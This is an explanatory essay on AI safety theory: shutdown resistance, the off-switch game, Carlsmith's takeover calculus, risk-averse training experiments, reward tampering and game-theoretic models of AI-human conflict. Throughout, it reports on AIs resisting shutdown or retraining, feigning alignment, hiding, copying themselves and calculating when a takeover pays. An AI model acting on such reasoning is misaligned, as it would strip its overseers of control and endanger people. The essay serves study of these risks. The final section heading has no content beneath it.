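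The third theorem covers cases where an AI must give something up to tamper with its shutdown button. A reasonably patient AI would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If someone is going to switch it off tonight, it will give up today's 50 facts to block the button and find 101 tomorrow. A more patient AI would give up even more. This is a problem for developers, because an AI that can't plan for tomorrow isn't very useful.

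Developers could try training an AI to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. The AI might learn to avoid only the methods it encountered in training, and then find another, such as making a decoy button or talking people out of pressing the real one. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it when tampering offered an unusually large gain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) concludes that the penalty for evading shutdown should be infinitely larger than anything the AI could gain from its task.

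Another option is to give up Completeness. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect as many coins as possible in a simple game of any given length, but to have no preference between shorter and longer games. Such an agent has no reason to prolong its life. Thorstad objects that this training hurts performance. In one example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. An agent with no preference about length presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the longer game offered a thousand coins.

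Thorstad also argues that the first theorem ignores people's ability to ask an AI to shut down. Thorstad's dog will eat something disgusting on a walk if nobody intervenes, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is a sign that carrying on may be dangerous, and an AI that cares about human wishes has a further reason to obey. The dog does not always do what Thorstad wants, "but he will not eat me", and an AI likewise needn't be perfectly obedient for such requests to prevent a catastrophe.

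This is a good reply for most AIs people are likely to want. Thorstad accepts that it would not work for an AI that cared little about human preferences, and asks for an argument that such an AI is likely. An indifferent AI, by definition, does not care about human preferences. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would have no reason to listen to a warning that its factory was about to poison a city, though it would listen if the warning was that the factory was on fire.

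Even so, an AI can resist shutdown without taking over. Thornley's list of ways an AI could resist includes hiding, deceiving people, negotiating with them and copying itself to other servers, all of which can leave people in charge. Any of these would be enough for an AI that only wanted to fetch coffee, but they are less reliable over long periods. If an AI in hiding has a 1 percent chance each year of being caught and switched off, its chance of being caught within a century is about 63 percent. An AI that wanted to make paperclips for millions of years would gain a great deal by ending that risk for good.

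### An AI with a reason to keep its switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI that would want people to be able to switch it off. Its goal is to do what is best for a particular human, but it is unsure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or show the human the plan and wait for them to either let it go ahead or switch the AI off.

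For example, suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its plan is worth 10 to the human and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Switching off is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if the human always judges correctly.

The robot gains 4 by waiting, because the human will stop the plan only if it is harmful.

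Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting at once only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95 percent sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so waiting is better only if the human is wrong less than 5 percent of the time. When a good plan would gain as much as a bad one would lose, as here, the robot should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is certain has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

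*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. A superintelligence poses a difficulty because it might become very sure of what people want while people keep making mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot with another way to learn what the human wants might disable the switch first, then learn, and then decide.

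An indifferent AI gains nothing by waiting for a human to approve its plan. For a paperclip maximiser, the human's decision contains no information about whether the plan would be good for paperclips. If the plan is worth U paperclips and the human lets it proceed with probability p, waiting is worth p × U, which is less than the U the AI gets by acting at once. The off-switch game describes an AI that developers might try to build, and it offers no protection if they end up with an indifferent one.

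### Changing its goals

Retraining can be worse for an AI's goal than shutdown. A paperclip maximiser that is off makes no paperclips, but a retrained one might use the paperclip factories to make something else. If people could no longer retrain it, the AI could rely on its future self to keep pursuing its goal. Shutdown also makes retraining easier. *Human Control* (2023) observes that a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. So an AI that wants to keep its goal has a second reason to prevent people from shutting it down.

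A misaligned AI could pretend to be aligned, which would be easier than taking power. Developers often retrain an AI because they dislike something it does, so behaving as they wish could protect its goal. But while it pretends, it is doing their work instead of its own, and they may retrain it anyway to make a better product. Pretending makes most sense for an AI that expects a better opportunity to pursue its goal later.

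An AI with good intentions might resist retraining too. Thornley notes that developers might succeed in making an AI want the particular things people want now, but fail to give it the more general goal of doing whatever people want. If people later changed their minds, the AI would still want the old things, and would have a reason to stop people from updating it.

### Building a rival

People who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first even if humans themselves could not. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nate Soares (2023) gives this as one reason an indifferent AI would kill everyone. He thinks killing people would be easier than building everything to withstand any future rival, or monitoring people who were trying to evade surveillance.

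Commenters on the post disputed this. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to be almost certain that humans would never seriously inconvenience it. Another commenter suggested assigning several superintelligent AI police to each human, which could also run the places where people lived and would use little energy compared with human bodies.

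A rough calculation supports the reply, at least for an AI that can use most of the Sun's energy. Eight billion people use about 100 watts each, or 0.8 trillion watts in total, which is about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output. That power would matter more to an AI that had only just won and was still confined to Earth, because it is about 4 percent of the energy the world uses today. Christiano also thinks that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict.

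But everyone in this exchange is discussing humans who have already lost power. People who are permanently guarded and can't build a computer system their guards dislike no longer decide their own future. The threat that humans might build a rival gives an AI a strong reason to disempower them, but a much weaker reason to kill them.

A misaligned AI could get some protection from rival AIs without removing humans from power, for instance by supporting an international ban on new superintelligences. But people could repeal or break the ban. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how the fear of being overtaken could drive the United States and China to race, and the same fear would make a ban hard to maintain. Once AIs can design AIs, other AIs could also create rivals, so an AI that had every human under guard would still have to worry about other AIs.

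### Holding resources

Humans control nearly all the land, power stations and computer chips. An AI would gain from having more of these and from not needing permission to use them. A government that limits an AI's electricity or computing power can slow it down without switching it off or changing its goals.

An AI with modest needs could earn money and buy what it wanted, if people were willing to trade with it and kept their side of the deal. It might also go where nobody would object, such as the asteroids. Soares answers that an indifferent AI can take the resources in space and those on Earth too. As with the theorem, this holds only if the AI gains more than it loses by taking both. An AI that needs only a few more data centres would probably use fewer resources buying them than fighting a war. People are more of a problem for an AI that wants as much as it can get, because they may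 refuse to sell their farmland or allow factories on it at any price.

### Needing people to keep the machines running

A misaligned AI would also need the humans who get in its way. It runs on chips that wear out and need power and cooling. People run the power stations, repair the power lines, mine and refine the metals, and operate the chip factories, which depend on parts and chemicals from specialist firms in many countries. If all these people died or stopped working, the AI would stop running soon afterwards.

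In late 2026, AI systems still depend almost entirely on people for physical work. Robots do well at repetitive jobs in factories designed around them, and companies are testing more general robots, but no country has a power grid or a chip industry that robots could run and repair by themselves. AI has advanced much faster at computer work than at manual work, so a system could plausibly be smarter than its operators and still need them to replace a burnt-out power transformer.

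Commenters on Soares's post disagreed about how quickly a much more capable AI could free itself. One listed energy, materials, cooling and robots' ability to handle objects among the limits on its growth, and thought that no amount of intelligence would get around all of them in hours or days. Another agreed that hours or days would be too short, but expected technologies as advanced as nanotechnology to take closer to one year than ten, and possibly only a month.

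Dependence on human labour protects people's lives better than it protects their power. The AI needs engineers to come to work, which they can do without having a vote. Workers have kept power stations running under occupying armies, and an AI could also hire people who didn't know who was paying them. It would have to keep enough people alive and organised to run a modern economy, so it couldn't kill nearly everyone, but it could still kill some people to frighten the rest.

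Workers could also strike or sabotage the machines, so the AI has a reason to wait until robots can replace the workers before it tries to take control. But an AI that expects its developers to replace it next year cannot wait ten years for better robots, so it might try to take over early and keep people on as workers.

The AI may not have to do anything hostile to stop depending on humans. Companies are already paying for research into robots that can do manual work, because robots would save them wages. Soares compares what might follow to the history of horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. The remaining horses are kept because some people like them. An indifferent AI doesn't like people, so once robots could do all the work, it would no longer need to keep anyone alive for their labor. It would still need a reason to kill them, or to do something that killed them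 as a side effect.

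## Which goals make taking control worthwhile

People get in a misaligned AI's way, but removing them from power takes effort, might fail, and might involve things the AI would rather not do. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) therefore treats takeover as a choice. Takeover here means that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power against human wishes. The AI compares what it expects from its most promising takeover plan with the best outcome it can expect, by its own goals, if it doesn't try to take over.

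Gallow and Thorstad had already objected that power can be useful without being worth what it takes to get it. Carlsmith largely agrees, and considers the discussion of instrumental convergence one of the weakest parts of his 2021 report.

### What the AI has to be like

The comparison only matters for an AI that meets several conditions. The AI has to be able to make plans, and those plans have to drive what it does. A language model, for example, might be able to produce a good plan without choosing its own words by planning. The AI also has to stick to its plans, unlike someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't.

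The AI also has to consider takeover as an option. Someone going out for coffee never thinks of conquering the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea at once if it came up. Carlsmith contrasts this with a guiltless sociopath who has never thought of robbing an elderly neighbour but would gladly do it. An AI that is like the sociopath is safe only until it thinks of takeover. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that if developers consistently gave low reward to AIs that considered such plans, even a superhuman planner might not look for them.

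The remaining conditions concern the AI's goals. It has to care at least a little about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and then help bring that outcome about. Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that meet most of these conditions, because an AI that can run a business for a year has to plan and care how the year turns out. In a 2025 revision of the framework, Carlsmith added that AI agents already met many of them.

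### The comparison

The revision gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. Five things affect whether she should, and the same five apply to an AI. As a formula, the AI attempts a takeover if

p × S + (1 − p) × F − M > B

- p is the chance of success. The employee puts hers at 50 percent.
- S is the value of success. She would have the $10 million, but she would have to spend it abroad under a false name.
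- F is the value of failure. The hack might simply not work, or she might go to prison.
- M is how much she dislikes the means, in this case lying and stealing.
- B is the value of the best peaceful option, which for her is keeping her job and salary.

The formula simplifies Carlsmith's framework a little, since he counts the dislike of the means only in the cases where the attempt succeeds.

S has to be the value of the takeover the AI could actually achieve. Carlsmith points out that someone might like to be given a flourishing kingdom but not want to rule it after destroying it with nuclear weapons. Success is also worth less to an AI that needs allies with other goals, because it would have to share the gains with them.

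Suppose an AI values resources without limit, so that twice as much is always twice as good, and doesn't care how it gets them. Suppose also that it would get a millionth of the resources within reach if it stays peaceful, all of them if it takes over, and none if it tries and fails. A takeover is then worth attempting if the chance of success is better than one in a million. If the chance is one in a thousand, the attempt is worth, on average, a thousand times as much as staying peaceful.

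Now suppose another AI would get 95 percent of what it wants without taking over. Success is again worth 1 and failure 0, so it would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 95 percent. If it also dislikes the means of takeover as much as losing 5 percent of its goal, it won't make the attempt even when it is certain to win. The same dislike would only raise the first AI's threshold from one in a million to about 5 percent.

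The consequences of failure also matter. If the second AI expected people to be lenient and leave it with half of what it wanted after a failed attempt, it would need only a 90 percent chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments, such as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, depend heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If so, p is close to 1, and the risk of failure hardly affects the AI's choice. The AI can probably also find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. Its choice then depends only on whether S is greater than B, and the second AI would take over to gain its last 5 percent. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligence could have such easy and varied routes to takeover. For weaker AIs, he sees no simple argument, only a list of difficulties that become more worrying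 as takeover gets easier.

The formula describes a single moment, but an AI can also wait. Suppose its chance of success is 10 percent now and would be 90 percent in a year, with a 30 percent risk that its developers replace it before then. Waiting gives it a 63 percent chance (0.7 × 0.9). Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay expects AIs in this position to look for harmless-looking plans that quietly improve their odds. So an AI behaving well while its odds are poor is weak evidence that its goals are safe.

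### How much it wants, and for how long

The paperclip maximiser is like the first AI, except that it wants to keep making paperclips indefinitely. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill work out that if an AI of this sort had a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, only a guarantee of more than half the universe would satisfy it.

It is less clear why anyone would end up with such an AI. Carlsmith says that the classic arguments often assume an AI that cares about the entire future, while companies mostly want results within a year or perhaps five. Still, developers who train an AI to be harmless might accidentally get one that wants to minimise harm for all time. And a commenter pointed out that companies deliberately train AIs to care about the law and ethics, neither of which has a time limit.

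Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that even a limited goal, which looks much safer, could lead an AI to take over the world. In his example, an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip can never be completely sure that it has done so, and it might take over to count the paperclip again and make spares.

The formula shows when this would happen. Suppose the AI is 99.9 percent sure that its paperclip exists, and ruling the world would raise this to 99.9999 percent. If a failed takeover would get the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least slightly more than 99.9 percent. The AI would have to be more confident that it can take over than that its paperclip exists. Carlsmith makes the same point with a 1 percent risk of failure, which is already too high. The AI could also make ten more paperclips without taking over.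 It would then be even surer that at least one exists, so a takeover would add even less.

Bostrom is right that an AI with a limited goal still has some reason to take over, but that reason is tiny unless takeover requires almost no effort or risk. This is true only if the AI can nearly achieve its goal peacefully, and some limited goals don't allow that. For example, an AI might want only a single mile-wide telescope in the middle of London. People would refuse, so the peaceful option would be worth almost nothing to it, and it might attempt a takeover at odds as poor as the paperclip maximiser would accept.

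Goals can also be limited in amount without being limited in time. If an AI wants one paperclip to survive for a million years, and the risk of losing it is one in a million each year, the paperclip has only about a 37 percent chance of lasting. A takeover that would permanently remove the risk is then worth attempting if its chance of success is above 37 percent.

An AI whose goals run out soon has much less to gain from taking control. If it has to bring someone coffee within five minutes, and conquering the world takes longer than that, conquest wouldn't help. Impatience has a similar effect. An AI that values each day half as much as the day before would value a prize 30 days away about a billionth as much as the same prize today. How safe this is depends on how quickly an AI could take over, and, as Thornley pointed out, impatience also makes an AI less useful.

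Short-term goals don't protect people's lives. Suppose an AI wants its factory to produce as much as possible by tonight, and can speed up production by dumping poison in a river. It has no interest in ruling anyone, but it also has no reason to avoid deaths that the poison would cause next week.

### Rules about means

Carlsmith would call Thorstad's reluctance to rob a bank an "inhibition". Developers can try to give AIs inhibitions against lying, hacking or killing.

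A clever AI might find a plan that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. For example, it could mislead people using only true statements, or get around a rule against killing by designing another system without that rule. Very broad rules don't solve this, because the AI has to remain useful, and a rule against contributing to any death would stop it from designing a car.

This worry is greatest when the AI has many ways to win. If the only workable plan involves breaking into data centres and deceiving the people who run them, a fairly crude dislike of hacking and deception might be enough to deter it, and Carlsmith thinks ordinary training against bad behaviour could sometimes produce that dislike. But the dislike has to be strong relative to the prize. The AI that would get a millionth of the prize in peace still attacks with a 6 percent chance of winning if it considers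 using those means as bad as losing 5 percent of the prize.

A rule can protect people's lives without protecting their power, or the reverse. An AI that will not kill but is willing to rule might seize control by blackmail and leave everyone alive. It might also let people starve, since a rule against killing doesn't necessarily require it to feed them. An AI with a rule against seizing power would leave governments alone but could still buy up the farmland people need to survive.

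### Disliking risk

The first AI gambles because a huge prize can make up for terrible odds. For most people it can't, and few would stake everything they own on a small chance of ruling the world. Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs to be similarly averse to risk, so that each further dollar or computer chip matters less to them than the last. They suggest a formula for the value the AI places on having w dollars:

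u(w) = 1 − e<sup>−0.01w</sup>

The value rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1, however large w becomes. With $394, the AI has 98 percent of the value it would get from owning the universe.

Suppose this AI has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. Failure would leave it with nothing, so the attempt is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If people offer it $394 to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51 percent chance that they will pay, cooperating is worth 0.51 × about 0.98, which is very slightly more than 0.5 before rounding. An AI that valued resources without limit would want more than half the universe. An AI's attitude to risk therefore greatly affects what deal would keep it peaceful.

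Under the formula, though, no amount of money is enough if the AI thinks it has a 52 percent chance of taking over and a 51 percent chance of being paid, because even an infinite payment would be worth only 0.51. Thornley and MacAskill accept that the approach wouldn't restrain an AI that was nearly certain to win. They hope it would work on earlier AIs, which could then help to make later ones safe.

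Risk aversion can also be dangerous in an AI that cares about people. Thornley and MacAskill warn that an AI that cared only about human welfare, and disliked risk this much, could try to drive humanity extinct to rule out even a tiny chance of a future full of suffering. They advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the sole goal of maximising welfare. They expect that paying the AI would usually help here too, because it could use the money to make a bad future slightly less bad.

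Some experiments have tested whether training can make an AI averse to risk. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to choose cautiously between gambles for modest sums, then offered it imaginary gambles for sums 98 orders of magnitude larger. It chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", about 65 percent of the time, up from 2.45 percent before training, so the caution carried over at least partly to the larger gambles.

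Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried a different method on four newer models. They wrote a first-person description of a cautious character and trained each model to act as if it always had the description in front of it. They also changed the format of the test. When they asked models to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a list of options, those trained on example gambles often staked the entire budget on the risky bet. Across the altered tests that measured caution, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for the other methods. On the two Gemma models, the other methods did as well or better. All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, which the researchers had not intended.

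These results show that models can stay cautious about sums well beyond those used in training. But the money was imaginary, so a model lost nothing by turning it down. The failures when the format changed also give reason to doubt that this caution would hold when a model had a real opportunity to take over, which would look quite unlike a list of gambles.

### Wanting the reward itself

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced AI that learns from rewards might come to care about the reward itself instead of what its developers meant to encourage.

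Suppose a robot receives a reward whenever its owner sees that the kitchen is clean and presses a button. The robot could conclude that the reward is for a clean kitchen or that it is for the signal from the button. Every reward it has received came with the signal, so nothing it has observed can rule out the second conclusion. A clever robot therefore has a reason to try sending the signal itself. If this works, it no longer needs a clean kitchen or its owner to get the reward.

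According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced system of this kind would outcompete humans for energy and leave none for growing food. Sending a signal takes very little energy, but once the system receives the highest possible reward at every moment, the only thing left to improve is the chance that this continues. As with the AI that wants its paperclip to last a million years, almost any extra resource could help to guard the signal.

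The danger depends on how far ahead the AI looks. An AI that cares only about its reward in the next hour gains nothing from protecting that reward for a century. One that looks further ahead but can count on people to reward it well has something to lose by attacking them. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sightedness, risk aversion and several other possible remedies, but have concerns about each.

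Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for designs that remove the reason to tamper. For instance, an AI that judges possible futures by its present reward function would have no reason to rewrite the function to give high scores for nothing. This does not make the AI safe in general. If the present function rewards paperclips, the AI still has all the paperclip maximiser's reasons to seek power. Turner's warning about reward also implies that a system trained with rewards may not end up pursuing reward at all.

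### Many goals, and everyone's welfare

An AI might care about several things, and taking control could help with one while interfering with another. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and also wants to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would make the paperclip more certain, but it would mean leaving home for a month of hacking and construction, so this person would stay home.

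An AI's goals can deter it from taking over if a takeover would spoil something it wants. Suppose 99 percent of what an AI wants is pleasant daily work with people, and the other 1 percent is all the resources in the universe. If a takeover would end the work, success is worth 0.01 and not attacking is worth 0.99, so the AI never attacks. If it could take over and keep the work, success would be worth 1, and it would attack if its chance of success were above 99 percent. Carlsmith accepts that an AI might be powerful enough to have both, but notes that the argument then requires an even more capable AI.

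Most of the AIs described so far could be indifferent to human welfare, but an AI that values it exactly as much as anyone else's could also be dangerous. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an AI Frontiers essay by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, criticises total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing. This view gives humans no special priority. If AIs can feel, and can get more happiness than people from the same amount of energy, giving all the energy to AIs might produce the greatest total. Philosophers call a being that turns resources into happiness this efficiently a "utility monster".

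Suppose the energy that gives one person one unit of wellbeing would give AIs a thousand. An AI that wants the greatest total wellbeing would lose 999 units by spending that energy on the person, so it lets the person die even though it values their wellbeing as much as anyone else's. Such an AI could also have a reason to take power if people voted to keep AIs under human control, because it might see the vote as a huge loss of future happiness.

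Hendrycks discusses a compromise that Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman have described, in which AIs get 99.99 percent of resources and humans keep 0.01 percent. The human share could be materially generous, since 0.01 percent of the Sun's output is nearly 50 billion times the power that eight billion human bodies use. But an AI that strictly maximised total happiness would have no reason to agree, because that 0.01 percent could support a vast number of happy AIs. Humans would need some priority over other beings for the compromise to last.

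Hendrycks is mainly worried about people at AI companies who hold this view and might hand power to AIs that share it. Replies in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, an online discussion of the essay, object that a utilitarian can easily favour human survival, for example because AIs might feel nothing or might suffer. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* accepts that an impartial utilitarian has no built-in preference for a human future over an AI one, but adds that extinction would be a disaster for the people alive at the time. A utilitarian AI would count their loss, but it could still cause extinction if it expected enough happiness afterwards.

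Another reply is that a misaligned AI would pursue some arbitrary goal, so it would not maximise anyone's wellbeing. This is a good reason to think that an impartially benevolent AI is unlikely to arise by accident. The reply doesn't apply if developers build such an AI on purpose, in which case it would not be misaligned.

The table shows how each goal bears on human power and human lives. It leaves out the need for human workers and any slight concern for humans, either of which could give an AI a reason to spare people whatever else it wanted.

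| What the AI wants | Reason to displace humans | Reason to spare them |
|---|---|---|
| As many resources as possible, indefinitely | Strong, even at poor odds | None |
| A limited amount of something | Weak if people allow it, strong if they forbid it | None, though it may have little use for what they live on |
| Results within hours or days | Weak, because a takeover takes too long | None, and later deaths don't count |
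| Some goal, within rules about means | Only if a workable plan keeps to the rules | A rule against killing rules out attack but may allow starvation |
| Some goal, with a strong dislike of risk | Weak, unless success seems likelier than a peaceful reward | None from the dislike of risk itself |
| Its own reward | Strong if it looks far ahead | None once it can send the reward itself |
| Many things at once | Weak if a takeover would spoil some of them | Depends on whether people's lives are among them |
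| The greatest total wellbeing, with no priority for humans | Strong if humans stand in the way of happier AIs | Some, but the happiness of AIs can outweigh it |

An AI that wants results by tonight has little reason to take power and no reason to keep anyone alive. A benevolent AI could have reason to do both if it expects to govern better than people do.

### What peace would be worth

Much of this depends on the AI having something to lose. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay put the value of peaceful options to a misaligned AI at "very close to zero", because they expect its values to have almost no overlap with human ones and doubt that people could credibly promise it a share of the distant future. Thornley and MacAskill describe the present situation similarly, saying that people would soon modify or shut down an AI that openly started making paperclips.

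If the best peaceful option is worth nothing to the AI, it no longer matters whether its goals are limited or unlimited. When B and F are both zero and the AI doesn't mind the means, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile, even for an AI that wants a single paperclip.

The researcher Matthew Barnett answers that an AI could get rich lawfully. It could argue for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips. War is expensive and might fail, and any AIs whose goals a takeover would set back would be on the other side. Barnett adds that hardly anyone shares all of their neighbours' values, yet others don't usually seize their property because of it.

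This is a strong answer for an AI with modest goals, provided that it can keep what it earns. It can't count on that now, and AI Frontiers reports that several US states have moved to ban legal status for AIs. The answer is weaker for an AI that wants as much as possible of something, such as paperclips, because even an enormous number might be a millionth of what it could have by taking control.

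Competition from other AIs could change that comparison. Suppose a thousand AIs with different goals would have to join forces to win, and each would get a thousandth of the resources. An AI that could earn half its share through lawful business would need a better than 50 percent chance of winning, while one that could earn only a millionth of the total would need a chance of just over one in a thousand. So Barnett's argument works for an AI with unlimited goals only if lawful business would earn it nearly as much as its share of a conquest.

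People could lose out in that case too. Another commenter pointed out that AIs might stay within the law and still persuade people to accept starvation for the sake of a growing robot economy. Barnett concedes that the argument doesn't cover a peaceful and lawful transfer of control. For an AI that wants as much as it can get, a peaceful option would compete with conquest only if AIs already owned a large part of the world.

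## Whether an AI and humans would bargain or fight

People who fear an attack by an AI can offer it more to keep the peace, so its best peaceful option isn't fixed. The two sides can make a deal even if they want different things. Two countries can want the same province, care nothing for each other's citizens and still divide it, because both would lose soldiers and money in a war. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon gave an influential explanation of why wars happen anyway, and *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies it to AI.

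### The cost of fighting

Suppose an AI and humanity both want the same resources, worth 100. If they fight, the AI has a 70 percent chance of winning everything, and the war does 10 worth of damage to each side.

- The AI expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from fighting.
- Humans expect 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20.

Any split that gives the AI between 60 and 80 is better for both sides than a war. The range is 20 wide because the two sides would together lose 20 in a war. In Goldstein's version, a war destroys part of the resources. If it destroys a fifth of them, the range is 56 to 76.

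The AI's reason for wanting the resources doesn't affect this calculation. A paperclip maximiser would accept 65 without a fight for the same reason a greedy king would. But the most humans could get by bargaining is the value of their chance of winning plus the AI's losses from fighting, which here is 30 + 10 = 40. An AI with 60 to 80 percent of the world's resources might well decide humanity's future, so humans could avoid a war and still be disempowered.

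### Disagreeing about who would win

The two sides can't reach a deal if, between them, they are too optimistic about winning. Suppose that 100 is at stake, war would cost each side 10, and the AI puts its chance of winning at 90 percent while humans put the AI's chance at 50 percent. The AI then expects 80 from a war and humans expect 40, so a deal would have to give them 120 in total, more than there is to divide. With these costs, no deal is possible if the AI's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points above the humans' estimate of it. If both sides are pessimistic about their own chances, they can settle easily.

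Goldstein thinks AIs and humans are unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war. The odds are hard to estimate because nobody has fought a war like this before, and an AI's score on a multiple-choice test reveals little about how well it would fight. The war might be more about controlling networks than territory, and germs could kill people without harming software. Two sides could be equally unsure and still agree, so Goldstein also gives reasons why their estimates might differ. AIs and humans may analyse the same evidence differently, leaders who see AI as a mere tool may never consider that it could win, and both sides have a reason to bluff.

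An AI could reduce the disagreement by showing what it can do, but some abilities lose their value once people know about them. If it proves it can break into a power grid, for example, the operators will fix the flaw it used. Goldstein recommends better tests of AI abilities, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. Developers have other reasons to want the tests and the research, so this disagreement may be the easiest of the three problems to reduce.

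### When the AI is getting stronger

Two sides that agree on the current odds can still face a commitment problem, in which both would gain from a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it. Suppose everyone expects the AI's chance of winning to rise soon from 70 to 95 percent. The AI would then expect 85 from a war, so it would accept no deal that left humans more than 15. Humans expect 20 from fighting now, so they have a reason to strike before the odds change. The AI can foresee this, which gives it a reason to strike even sooner.

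The AI could promise to leave humans 25 permanently. Both sides would prefer that to a war today, but the AI would gain by breaking its promise once it was stronger.

The AI could also compensate humans in advance. Suppose the resources produce 100 a year for two years, the AI's chance of winning a war rises after the first year, and whoever wins keeps everything from then on. Humans expect 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 from fighting at once. If the AI gives them 40 in the first year, they can still get up to 15 in the second, so waiting is better for them. This works badly when most of what is at stake lies in the future. If the resources last eleven years, humans expect 320 from fighting at once. Even if the AI gave them the entire first year's 100, they could count on at most 60 more over the other ten years.

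Goldstein expects AI to keep getting stronger because developers are using more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs can help build better AIs. A similar fear of a rival's growing power led Israel to bomb an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Sudden jumps in power are the most dangerous. Fearon later argued that rational parties may be able to keep renegotiating if power shifts gradually. This could prevent a war, but humans could still lose control, because each new deal could leave them with a little less.

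Some deals would shift power between the two sides. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker and can expect worse terms next time, as can humans who let an AI improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, since even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power to the AI.

This seems the most serious of the three problems because AI abilities are changing quickly and nobody can promise that the change will stop.

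### Keeping a war limited

The third problem mainly concerns how destructive a war would become once it started. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by doing whatever the other does, so it should limit the war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

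Human enemies often manage this without an agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how in terms of focal points, options that stand out so clearly that people can settle on them without talking. If players win a prize for all guessing the same positive number, they tend to guess 1. In war, a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a focal point.

Such limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose. An AI may have no civilians or cities, and its data centres may be inside human cities, where an attack on them would kill people. Goldstein suggests that governments could create similarities by publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of computers, or by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. A territory would also give AIs a base from which to grow stronger, which could make the commitment problem worse.

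### When attacking is each side's best move

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* starts from a bleaker model, in which humans and the AI cannot make a binding deal. Each side either attacks the other or ignores it. The first number in each cell is what humans get, and the second is what the AI gets.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
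| Humans ignore the AI | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Attacking is better for humans whatever the AI does, and the same is true for the AI. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

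Salib and Goldstein count it as an attack when humans switch the AI off, retrain it or force it to work only on human goals. Developers already do such things routinely, so a misaligned AI could reasonably expect an attack.

The exact numbers are arbitrary, but the result holds only if striking first gives a large advantage. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models are possible and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

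Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down might seem better. Suppose humans want to make the AI work for them, and its work is worth 5,000 to them if they give it nothing. They could treat it well enough to give it 1,500 and keep 3,500. The AI would then rather obey than fight, which would get it 1,000, and humans would rather use the AI than leave it alone, which would get them 3,000. But if the AI's work is worth only 3,999, giving it the 1,000 it could get by fighting leaves humans with 2,999, so they would rather leave it alone. The arrangement also requires the AI to trust a promise that humans would gain by breaking.

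### Contracts, property and lawsuits

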